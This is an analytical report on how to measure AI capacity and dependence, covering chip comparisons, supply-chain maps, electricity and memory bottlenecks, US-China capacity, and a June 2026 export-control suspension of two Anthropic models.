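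### Many weak chips or a few strong ones

Two large systems show how much the choice of unit can change a comparison. In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 Blackwell chips.

The table compares them on 16-bit arithmetic, which both kinds of chip can do. Epoch AI's production estimates imply the speed used for the 910C, about 780 trillion such operations per second. The Blackwell figure uses the B200's speed from SemiAnalysis' list. The chips in Nvidia's rack run slightly faster than a standard B200, so the rack's true total is probably closer to 180 than 162.

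| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, whole system | 300 | 162 |
| Memory bandwidth, whole system (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Power, rough estimate (kilowatts) | 640 | 110 to 150 |

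The power figures are the least certain. Horinger, which uses the 910C and an older chip, needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A CloudMatrix amounts to about 300 H100-equivalents. In Nvidia's rack, the chips draw about one kilowatt each, and the other equipment probably accounts for the rest of the rack's power.

Huawei's system is nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's, even though Nvidia's chip is almost three times as fast as Huawei's. Nvidia's system delivers more than eight times as much performance per rack and two or three times as much per kilowatt. An operator with plenty of electricity and no legal way to buy Blackwell chips may reasonably care most about the speed of the whole system.

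The two countries' total capacity also depends on how many systems each company can build. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 430,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, enough for about 1,100 CloudMatrix systems. Nvidia's output for the year would fill about 82,000 racks of 72 chips each.

Even the single system's lead depends on the type of work. Blackwell chips run about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas the 910C doesn't natively support even 8-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia's rack may therefore be faster on work that tolerates such low precision.

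The newest systems differ even more in size. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 chips. Nvidia's new rack still has 72, but each of these Rubin chips is about 17 times as fast as an Ascend 950. The SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips as the rack but, on paper, does only about 6.5 times as many operations per second.

This comparison is less meaningful than the earlier one. Huawei cannot connect 8,192 chips so that they all communicate at full speed. It arranges them in groups of 64 and then 1,024, and data travelling between distant groups shares connections that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows the system. A buyer could also connect 114 Nvidia racks over an ordinary network, though data would move much more slowly between racks. Whether that counts as one system or 114 is partly a matter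 of definition, so it is better to compare how fast each arrangement does a particular job.

### From chips owned to work done

How much AI work an actor can do depends on more than how many chips it owns. A simple way to set out the rest is

work done = chips available × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × useful work per operation

A chip count gives part of the first factor, and TPP gives the second.

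Rented and smuggled chips make the first factor larger than official records suggest. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, its total is 50% higher than its legal chips provide. There is no comparable estimate for renting. But a country's total can overstate what its best developers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts much of the world's compute outside the leading laboratories.

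Age reduces the first factor, but only for some purposes. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the median time from the release of a leading chip to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Older chips can still run models for customers, but they make up a shrinking share of total compute because the compute in newly sold chips doubles about every nine months.

Software has a large effect on the third factor. On one Nvidia system, a chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, nearly five times as many. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI, which describes both cases, thinks Huawei's software could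 become competitive as more Chinese developers use it and expose its faults.

The last factor changes fastest. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Better chips explain little of that, since the computation a dollar buys doubles only about every two and a half years. Most of the fall must come from smaller models that do the same work, better software, and perhaps lower profit margins. A chip count from last year is therefore a poor guide to how much work the same chips can do today.

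### What chip counts still predict

Chip counts give reliable upper limits on computation. Horinger can do about 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, so it could do at most 1.2 × 10²⁷ in 90 days with every chip running at full speed. This calculation doesn't require knowing the owner's software, staff or intentions, so the stock of chips is a sufficient unit of analysis for this limit. Better algorithms could get more out of each operation without raising the limit.

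Chip counts also predict well when the gap is very large. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the company produces 6% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Software would have to give Huawei about a 17-fold advantage to close that gap, and at present it favours Nvidia. Measuring memory bandwidth instead of operations doesn't close the gap either. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's advantage for 2026 would be nearly 200-fold in operations and 71-fold in memory bandwidth.

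A similar argument applies to countries, with less certainty. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Even if smuggled chips missing from customs records made up a third of China's true total, its share would be only about 15%. These figures are based on where chips are located, though, and Chinese companies have been able to rent some chips abroad.

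Chip counts are much worse at predicting how far behind a country's best models will be. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the gap depended only on compute, and each country's stock grew at that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 21 months behind. The actual gap seems to be much smaller. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, four months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the gap in hacking skills is six to seven months, and the leading open-weight model in that area comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

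Open and closed models are an imperfect stand-in for China and the United States, and a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how much compute went into its best model. A follower can also learn from published methods and the leader's products, which saves it much of the compute the leader used to find out what works. This saves far less compute in serving customers, because every extra user or agent needs more chip time. China's chip shortage should therefore show up more clearly in how much AI its companies can run than in how good their best model is.

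## What the AI supply chain consists of

A count of finished chips leaves out the materials, machines and people needed to make more of them, as well as the data and labour that go into a model. Including these requires deciding where the supply chain starts and how finely to divide it, and researchers have made very different choices. In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) found that some scholars use "AI supply chain" mainly for the production of software, some for cloud services or data labelling, and others for everything from mines to discarded hardware.

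### Maps for different purposes

In 2025 Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), divided the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large models that other companies adapt) and applications. They treated each layer as a market because they wanted to know where a few firms dominate. By their figures, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for specialized chips, and three companies had nearly three quarters of the cloud computing market. More than 300 foundation models existed, but only a handful of firms produced them.

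This map shows how a company can use its strength in one layer to gain an advantage in another. A company with its own cloud can train better models, and the people who use those models generate data for training the next ones. Big technology companies also provided 67% of the money that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023, sometimes on condition that the start-up use the investor's cloud. But the map has no separate layer for mines, power stations or the factories that make chip-making equipment.

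In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Nvidia's chief executive also divides AI into five layers and describes it as essential infrastructure, like electricity, rather than a single model (Huang, 2026). He is right that AI needs a great deal of hardware and energy, but he would also profit if governments took his advice and built AI infrastructure.

Muldoon and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into four "spheres": infrastructure (minerals, chips, software and data centres), preparation, deployment and electronic waste. As political and social researchers, they want to know who bears the burdens of AI and who resists them, so they trace one product, ChatGPT, from mining to disposal. They chose it partly because so much information about it is public. They acknowledge that the supply chain for a Chinese company's product would be very different, with much of the data labelling done inside China.

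*AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) argues that people know fairly well who the AI firms are but not how they depend on one another. Industry charts already list hundreds of these firms by category. Sarah Cen, who works with researchers at Stanford University, maps the links between them, with lines showing flows of products, data, computing power, money and staff. Clicking on a line brings up the evidence for it, for example that the French developer Mistral uses Google's cloud. The map could help to find a supplier whose failure would stop many others, or to trace a harmful product back to the companies that contributed to it. It could also reveal conflicts of interest, such as a director who sits on the boards of two firms that trade with each other.

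Cen's team deliberately uses only public sources, such as company filings, press releases and papers, because the gaps in them show which disclosure rules would help. Many contracts have confidentiality clauses, so a missing line on the map is weak evidence that no dependency exists. The team also found that a company's press release and its official filing may describe the same deal differently. The map probably covers companies listed on American stock markets best, since they have to file the most.

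Lawfare, a publication on law and security, advises against any definitive division of AI into layers because the field changes so quickly. A definitive division may also be impossible because regulators need different information. A competition authority, for example, needs to know who sells what to whom, which is of limited use to a labour inspector.

### The 137 elements of the Cambridge study

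Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy produced the most detailed of these maps. They published it in November 2026 in a policy paper, *The invisible AI supply chain*. A companion volume, *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), applies it country by country.

The framework has 14 layers and 137 elements. Some layers run from raw materials and very pure gases through silicon wafers, chips and servers to trained models, while others, such as governance standards and shipping routes, span the whole chain. An element is any single thing that people need in order to make or run AI systems, whether it is a material, an ability, a service or a background condition. Helium, chip design, data-centre capacity and public subsidy are all elements. The researchers also split the elements into 351 sub-elements and identified nearly 800 companies in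 56 countries and territories, according to *Третину глобального ланцюга постачань AI уряди не помічають у політиці та регулюванні*, an article about the policy paper in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

The researchers then examined 117 policy and regulatory documents from over 40 countries and territories, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They recorded which elements each document named and grouped the ways the documents dealt with those elements into six modes. The examples in the table are invented.

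| Mode | What the policy does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Commits public money | A subsidy for a chip-testing plant |
| Restrict | Limits an activity or attaches conditions | An export licence for gallium |
| Monitor | Lists or assesses an activity without obliging anyone to act | A register of critical minerals |
| Aspire | States a goal without a means of reaching it | A wish to lead the world in chip design |
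| Require | Imposes an obligation | A duty to report a data centre's energy use |
| Facilitate | Makes an activity easier | Quicker grid connections for data centres |

Without the modes, a government that hopes for a chip industry would look the same in the data as one that funds it.

About a third of the references concerned just four elements: public subsidy and state investment, standards and governance venues, hosting jurisdiction and data governance, and domain and sovereign datasets. About 46 of the 137 elements, or a third, did not appear in any document. Most of these belong to what the researchers call the "physical middle" of the chain, which includes chip design, chip packaging and testing, and AI server manufacturing. The documents also hardly mention chip design software, although three companies dominate that market.

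The concentration on four elements is not very surprising, because governments provide subsidies and set standards and data rules. Policy documents would mention these often even if their writers understood the whole chain perfectly. The missing third is more informative, but it needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted only the elements that policies explicitly name. A subsidy for "semiconductors" might pay for packaging without naming it. The sample also contains only two or three documents per jurisdiction on average, and a government may deal with chemicals or machine tools in a trade policy that never mentions AI. Nor is an omission always a mistake, since a government has little reason to write a policy about an input that its companies can easily buy from a dozen suppliers.

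According to Компьютерное Обозрение, 101 Japanese companies work in 69 of the supply chain's 137 elements, which puts Japan second to the United States and ahead of China. Japan's policy documents name only three of those 69. British policy also names only three elements, although Britain takes part in 41. Siyi Liu, the study's lead researcher, believes that many governments don't know their strengths and weaknesses in the chain. That may be true of the officials who write AI strategies, but Japan's industrial officials presumably know that the country makes silicon wafers, so part of the problem may be that the two groups don't talk to each other.

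### Headquarters and territory

The Cambridge researchers say a country has a "position" in an element if it helps supply that element, and they record two kinds. A headquarters-linked position means a company based in the country supplies the element, wherever its factories are. A territorial position means someone mines, makes or delivers the element inside the country, whoever owns the operation.

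Companies with headquarters in Switzerland account for nine positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including the assembly and testing of chips for other companies. An element that appears on both lists counts once in the combined total, so

total positions = headquarters-linked + territorial − overlap

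Switzerland therefore has nine or ten positions in all, and Vietnam has four or five. It also follows that the study records no production in Switzerland for at least eight of Switzerland's nine elements, and no Vietnamese supplier for at least three of Vietnam's four.

These differences affect what each government can do. Vietnam can inspect a foreign company's chip-testing plant, enforce labour law there and decide whether it may expand. It has much less say over which customers the plant serves or whether the owner builds the next one in Malaysia. Switzerland can tax and regulate its companies' head offices, but it has no control over a flood or strike at a plant abroad. Liu and Turobov say that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

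A company's headquarters and its owners can also be in different countries. Arm, whose chip designs are among Britain's main strengths, has its head office in Cambridge, but the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of it. A map that located companies by their shareholders would therefore place Arm in Japan.

Computing power raises the same problem. *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty" by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. It compares the location of the data centres, the provider's home country and the chip supplier's home country. A country can look sovereign on one of these measures and dependent on another, and the researchers conclude that the right measure depends on what its government wants. Attracting foreign-run data centres, for instance, can make a country's supply of computing power more secure.

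ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. 132 of them, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Since Nvidia, a US company, sells most such chips, many of those countries would look dependent on the United States on a map of chip suppliers, though not on a map of data centres.

Vendors now sell "sovereign AI" to governments that want to reduce this dependence. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report on such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers argue that buyers gain control over where the machines are and whose law applies, but not over the technology underneath. That control is much more useful to a country whose main worry is a foreign court demanding its citizens' medical records than to one that fears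 losing access to new chips.

### What a count of elements leaves out

The number of positions a country holds is a simple sum:

N = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₃₇

Each x is 1 if the country takes part in that element and 0 if it does not. Helium and chip design each add one to the total, although chip design takes thousands of highly trained engineers and helium is a gas that companies extract and ship. The sum also does not reflect market share. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes over 95% of the world's supply of an insulating film that advanced chips need. This adds one to Japan's total, the same as a country would get if its firms made 1% of the supply.

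The total also depends on how the researchers divided the chain into elements. Each element contains between two and three sub-elements on average. If the researchers had counted those instead, a country that specializes in the most finely divided parts of the chain would have ranked higher without producing anything more. Japan's lead over China in the number of positions is therefore evidence that Japan's industry is broad, but not that Japan has more power over the supply of AI.

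Such a count can also hide a supplier's own suppliers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, but German and American companies control critical parts of those machines. *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous website, reports that three companies make the memory that AI chips use, but that all three rely on the same packaging and the same film. The site is a weak source by itself, though Ajinomoto's market share supports its claim about the film.

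The count is more useful as a checklist, because it includes things that a government's advisers might not have thought to ask about. To find out which of these would limit a country's capacity, they need other evidence, such as data on stocks, substitutes and the time needed to build a new plant.

### From a sheet of film to a running model

Ajinomoto is better known for seasoning than for electronics. Its film is a good example of how an obscure input affects a running model.

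| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Film | A chemical plant makes thin insulating sheets | Ajinomoto |
| Substrate | A factory layers the film with copper wiring to make the base on which a chip sits | Specialist manufacturers |
| Memory | A factory stacks memory chips on top of one another and connects them vertically | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Processor | A factory prints Nvidia's design on silicon with ASML's machines | TSMC |
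| Packaging | A plant mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side and fixes them to the substrate | Mostly TSMC |
| Server and data centre | Technicians install the finished chips and connect power, cooling and networks | Server makers and cloud companies |
| Model | The chips read the model's weights and produce text | A developer such as OpenAI |

Packaging is more than putting a chip in a case. The processor and the memory are millimetres apart, on a layer of silicon with thousands of very fine wires between them, and this is what lets data move so quickly. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model from the memory beside it. If the processor had to fetch the weights from elsewhere in the server through a standard expansion slot, which carries roughly 64 gigabytes per second, each reading would take

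70 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.1 seconds

That is about 52 times as long. If each token requires one reading, a chatbot serving one person would slow from at most 48 tokens a second to fewer than one, although the chip's TPP would be unchanged.

If Ajinomoto's plants closed tomorrow, the hospital's chatbot would keep working because the chips that run it already exist. The shortage would affect people waiting for new chips. In 2023 the research firm TrendForce estimated that ChatGPT needed 30,000 Nvidia processors. Each processor has its own substrate, so the shortage would soon affect a service growing at that scale.

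Gambacorta and Shreeti group every step up to the finished chip under "hardware", where Nvidia's market share is the most visible fact. Cen's map could show who buys from whom, if the companies have disclosed it. The Cambridge framework is the most useful here because it separates packaging from chip design, which lets readers ask whether any policy covers packaging.

### Labour, land and waste

AI harms some people who never use it and live far from any data centre. Two identical chips run a model equally well even if the tin in one came from a mine that polluted a river. An analysis of the chip alone can predict the model's speed, but it would miss the effects on people who live downstream of the mine.

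Muldoon and colleagues report that Nvidia obtained tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies. They also cite an estimate that 70% of deposits containing nickel, zinc, cobalt or tungsten are in the territories of Indigenous peoples and peasants. Because a deposit may not have been mined, this figure measures these communities' potential exposure to mining, not the harm it has already done.

It is also hard to say how much of the harm from mining is due to AI. Muldoon and colleagues mention communities in Chile's Atacama Desert that oppose lithium extraction because it uses so much water. Most lithium goes into batteries, chiefly for cars, so AI's part in that dispute is probably small. Chips for training AI in data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips, according to a 2024 estimate, though their share was growing and data centres also need a lot of copper and steel. The best measure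 would be the extra mining that AI causes, similar to the idea of marginal risk. A map of the supply chain can show that a mine and a model are connected, but it can't show how much extra mining AI causes.

The connection is more direct for data work, because labellers in Kenya and elsewhere do it specifically to train or moderate AI products. Companies have often hidden this connection. Muldoon and colleagues describe vendors who play down how much human labour their products need. Sama, a company that labels data and moderates content, received damaging publicity after its work was linked to Meta. Even when a contract is known, someone still has to find out what the workers earn, what they have to look at all day and what other jobs they could get.

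Banerjee and Hamza (2026), in *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, argue that such hidden work makes machines seem autonomous. They were responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had answered a question about AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy, including 20 years of food. They object that this judges people and server racks by the same standard of efficiency. More simply, the comparison needs the same boundary on both sides. If the human's energy use includes every meal since birth, the machine's should include the mines, the factories and the labellers' meals.

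Rebecca Mbaya, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, has spent almost two years interviewing African people who work on AI. *Following the Hidden Weight of AI Across the Supply Chain* (Mbaya, 2026) uses "hidden weight" to mean the human, environmental and political burdens that let a tool feel effortless to its users. At a conference in October, Mbaya asked the audience to examine an announcement of Microsoft's Maia 300 system. She did not dispute its accuracy, but a company can describe its hardware accurately and still leave out where the materials came from.

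Electronic waste is also easy to miss, because it appears years later. A chip may train one model, run several others for customers and reach a landfill long after the first model is retired. An estimate of the energy used to train that model would include neither the chip's later use nor its disposal. Muldoon and colleagues' map has only four parts, but one of them is waste, so it is a better guide to this problem than a map that divides chipmaking into dozens of steps and ends when the model is running.

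## Judging capacity and dependence from the whole chain

A list of inputs, even one as long as the Cambridge map's, doesn't show how much AI work an actor can do. For that, an analyst needs a rule for combining the inputs. The strictest rule assumes that no input can replace another. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and six wheels can build three bicycles, and more frames won't help. Output depends only on the scarcest input:

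Y = min(x₁/r₁, x₂/r₂, …)

Here Y is output, x₁ is the available amount of the first input, and r₁ is the amount of that input required per unit of output. The function "min" returns the smallest of the results.

In an invented example, a company owns 500,000 chips, each of which needs 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, and its site can draw 400 megawatts. Running every chip would take 800 megawatts. The number that can actually run is

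400,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.6 kilowatts = 250,000

Counting chips would therefore overstate the company's capacity by a factor of two. Another 100,000 chips would add no capacity, while each extra megawatt would power 625 idle chips. Once the site has 800 megawatts, more power would add capacity only if the company also added chips.

Electricity, the scarcest input, may also be one of the cheaper ones, but a shortage of it can leave expensive computing equipment idle. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that electricity generally costs American AI data centres less than 10% of their annual revenue. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building one.

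### When one input can replace another

The rule is often too strict. Suppose the company's chips work at 70% of their normal speed on half their normal power. The company could then run all 500,000 on 400 megawatts and do as much work as 350,000 chips at full speed. Extra chips would partly make up for the missing electricity.

Economists often describe partial replacement with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

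Y = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The sum runs over all the inputs. Each xᵢ is the amount available, here as a share of what full output needs, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The number ρ sets how easily the inputs replace one another, but the elasticity of substitution is easier to interpret:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If electricity becomes 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that is free to adjust will raise its ratio of chips to electricity by about σ%. The table shows output when a company has all the chips it needs but too little power, with chips and power weighted equally.

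| Elasticity σ | ρ | Output with 50% of the power | With 10% | With none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Towards −∞ | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 67% | 18% | 0% |
| 1 | Close to 0 | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 43% | 25% |
| Towards ∞ | Close to 1 | 75% | 55% | 50% |

The top row is the strict rule again. In the bottom row, the inputs replace each other freely and output is their weighted average. The choice of σ matters more as the shortage gets worse. If σ is 1 or less, losing all of any one input stops all output, however much there is of everything else.

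The formula uses a single σ, but a chip won't do anything useful on a tenth of its power, so no single value holds over the whole range of power. The formula also gives every pair of inputs the same σ, although a data centre can easily replace grid electricity with electricity from a gas turbine and can't replace electricity with memory. One remedy is to combine the sources of electricity first, using a high σ, and then combine electricity with chips, using a low σ.

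Replacement gets easier with time. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes how companies have coped with this year's shortage. The quickest measures bring small gains. TSMC, for example, has delayed maintenance to run its machines beyond their planned output, and Meta is keeping some older data centres in use for longer. AI companies also outbid smartphone makers for production slots, which worked well until their own demand approached the limits of some production lines. A new factory would add much more, but it takes two to four years to build. An estimate of σ therefore needs a time period. It will be close to zero for a chipmaker with a few weeks to respond.

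### Electricity in 2026

The world as a whole has plenty of electricity for AI. The International Energy Agency expects data centres of all kinds to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be around 3% of world electricity demand. The difficulty is getting several hundred megawatts to one site by a particular date.

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the wait for transformers at two to three years on average and for gas turbines at around five. In many places a grid connection can take five to ten years. If a developer orders everything on the same day, the opening date depends on the slowest item:

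time to opening = max(t₁, t₂, …)

Getting the transformers a year sooner does nothing for a site that is still waiting for its grid connection.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the cost of such waiting for a hypothetical data centre that draws 100 megawatts, uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips and is worth about $10 billion over its life. In the United States, opening a year late would cut that value by $543 million, while doubling electricity prices would cut it by $441 million. They conclude that governments hoping to attract data centres should worry more about speed than cheap power.

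This is probably right, but the ranking depends on which changes one compares. A six-month delay costs $353 million, less than the doubling in price does. The results also depend on customers continuing to pay about $10 an hour for each unit of Nvidia's equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

Their estimates of the time from project approval to first operation range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States. The American figure is low partly because developers install gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, which can save a year or more. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for data centres at scale. It calculates that, to be reliable, a site needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand.

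Both can be right, because a single developer can avoid the queue for the grid by using a turbine, but when hundreds of developers want turbines, they have to queue for those instead. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028.

Electricity may not have been the main limit in 2026. According to CNAS, power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production then became the tightest. The IEA reports that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. The limit also differs between companies. In late 2025 Microsoft still described energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that theirs had become chips.

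The two shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers have less reason to expand, and chips may then be scarce when the power arrives. Developers' plans are also a poor guide to future capacity. In January 2026, large users, mostly data centres, were waiting to connect more than 230 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, although the most the state has ever used at one time is 85 gigawatts.

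### The United States and China

The strict rule helps compare the two leading countries because their shortages are so different. The table combines figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and the IEA with Epoch AI's estimates of computing power and its dates for Huawei's Horinger site.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About three quarters | 10% to 15% |
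| Electricity generated in 2023 (terawatt-hours) | 4,300 | 9,500 |
| Data centre capacity in 2025, all kinds (gigawatts) | 52 | 28 |
| Projected data centre capacity in 2030 (gigawatts) | 100 | 67 |
| Time to build an AI data centre | About 24 months from approval | 20 months from land clearing at Horinger |

Build time is the weakest part of the comparison. Phillips-Robins and colleagues did not include China among their ten countries, and one site doesn't show how long building typically takes in a country. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had power for its first phase after only 13 months. China's government can override local opposition and speed up permits, so typical build times there may well be short, but these figures don't establish that.

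The difference in electricity is much clearer. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the China research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China will have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice what the United States will have. Much of it would come from coal plants that now sit idle more than half the time. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's rack for the same computation, so 280 gigawatts with Huawei's system would support only as much computation as about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia's. Rhodium Group still thinks that would be enough to match total American computing power in 2030, if China had the chips.

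It doesn't have them. On Rhodium Group's most favourable assumptions, China could make enough processor silicon for about 6 million Huawei chips in 2027. At 1.7 kilowatts each, roughly what a chip in a CloudMatrix uses, they would need

6 million × 1.7 kilowatts ≈ 10 gigawatts

That is about 4% of the power Rhodium Group expects to be available by 2030. On its least favourable assumptions, China makes 1.2 million chips and needs 2 gigawatts to run them. Even these figures may be too high, because every chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. The United States has banned its sale to China, and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has not yet shown that it can make this memory in large quantities.

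China's surplus electricity makes inefficient chips less of a handicap, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Another power station would add almost nothing to China's AI capacity today. The surplus matters more for forecasting, because if Chinese companies solve the memory problem, capacity could rise quickly with the power already available. If American companies got twice as many chips next year, many would soon be short of electricity. Comparing the two countries' current stocks of chips would miss this difference.

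### Measuring dependence

Dependence is about what happens when supplies stop, and a supplier's market share is only part of that. The time needed to find a replacement and the stock in hand matter too. A rough formula combines the three:

weeks of supply lost = s × T − K, or zero if that is negative

Here s is the share of supply that stops, T is the number of weeks until it returns or a replacement arrives, and K is the stock, measured in weeks of normal use. The formula assumes that the other suppliers carry on as before.

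Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about 85% of high-bandwidth memory. If a war stopped both and replacing them took two years, about the time the IEA gives for bringing a new chip factory into operation, the shortfall would be 85% of 104 weeks' normal supply, or about 88 weeks. Stocks of memory in general fell from almost four months in late 2024 to about three weeks in late 2025. Three weeks of stock would reduce the loss to 85 weeks, and four months to about 71, so neither would prevent a crisis.

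In a four-week stoppage, however, the shortfall would be 3.4 weeks. Four months of stock would easily cover that, and three weeks of stock nearly would. Stocks therefore protect well against short interruptions, but long ones require other suppliers.

Market share alone can overstate how much losing a supplier will disrupt chip production, as in the case of helium in 2026. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and have no equally good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war in the Middle East damaged its plants, and Taiwan and South Korea had been getting more than half of theirs from the Gulf. Yet the IEA's April report described manufacturers drawing on stocks and contracts with other suppliers to continue production.

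The three measures can differ greatly for inputs that all look essential.

| Input | Share from the main source | Time to replace it | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | About 85% from two companies | About two years for a new factory | Around three weeks for memory in general |
| The most advanced chips | About 90% from TSMC | Two to four years for a new factory | Chips already installed keep working |
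| A model that runs on its developer's machines | 100% from the developer | Hours to months, depending on the use | None |

Counting a country's equipment can overstate its capacity if the equipment depends on foreign servicing. Chinese chip factories own a lot of foreign machinery but rely on the foreign makers to service it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would force allied countries to stop that servicing, and the machines would then gradually fail.

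The time to replace an input also depends on why the supply stopped. If one American developer has a technical fault, its customers can move to another American developer the same day. Switching won't help if the United States government has restricted both.

### Eighteen days in June

The last row of the table became important on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to press reports that the law firm Mayer Brown summarizes, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards.

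The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the rule applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

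Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said the method it had seen mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, and its claim was hard to check because the government did not publish its own reasons at the time. The company and the administration had also been in open conflict since February over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected the order was a punishment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but that a letter this broad had no precedent.

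The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated remote access to a model as an export. That went against the department's long-standing advice on cloud services. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown found no such exemption for Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July.

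Between 11 June and 13 June, the data centres had the same chips and electricity, and the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed intact on Anthropic's machines. An inventory of chips or models would therefore have looked the same on both dates. But by 13 June customers could get no output from either model, because legal permission was missing and nothing else in the chain could replace it.

The order did not forbid American customers to use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were American. American customers therefore lost the service even though the developer, the chips and the power stations were in their own country. A reliable nationality check, which few people would list among the inputs to AI, would have kept the service running for them.

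How much a customer lost depended on what it used the models for. Someone drafting letters could switch to Opus 4.8 in a minute. If the hospital's chatbot had run on Fable 5, its vendor could have connected another model within hours, but the hospital would then have been advising patients with a system nobody had tested on chest pain. Repeating those tests might have taken longer than the 18 days the order lasted. An analyst would have had to examine the hospital's procedures as well as its vendor contract to see this.

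One short interruption at one company isn't enough to estimate how likely a longer one is. But it showed that the United States government was willing to cut off foreign users without warning, including those in allied countries.

### What control is worth paying for

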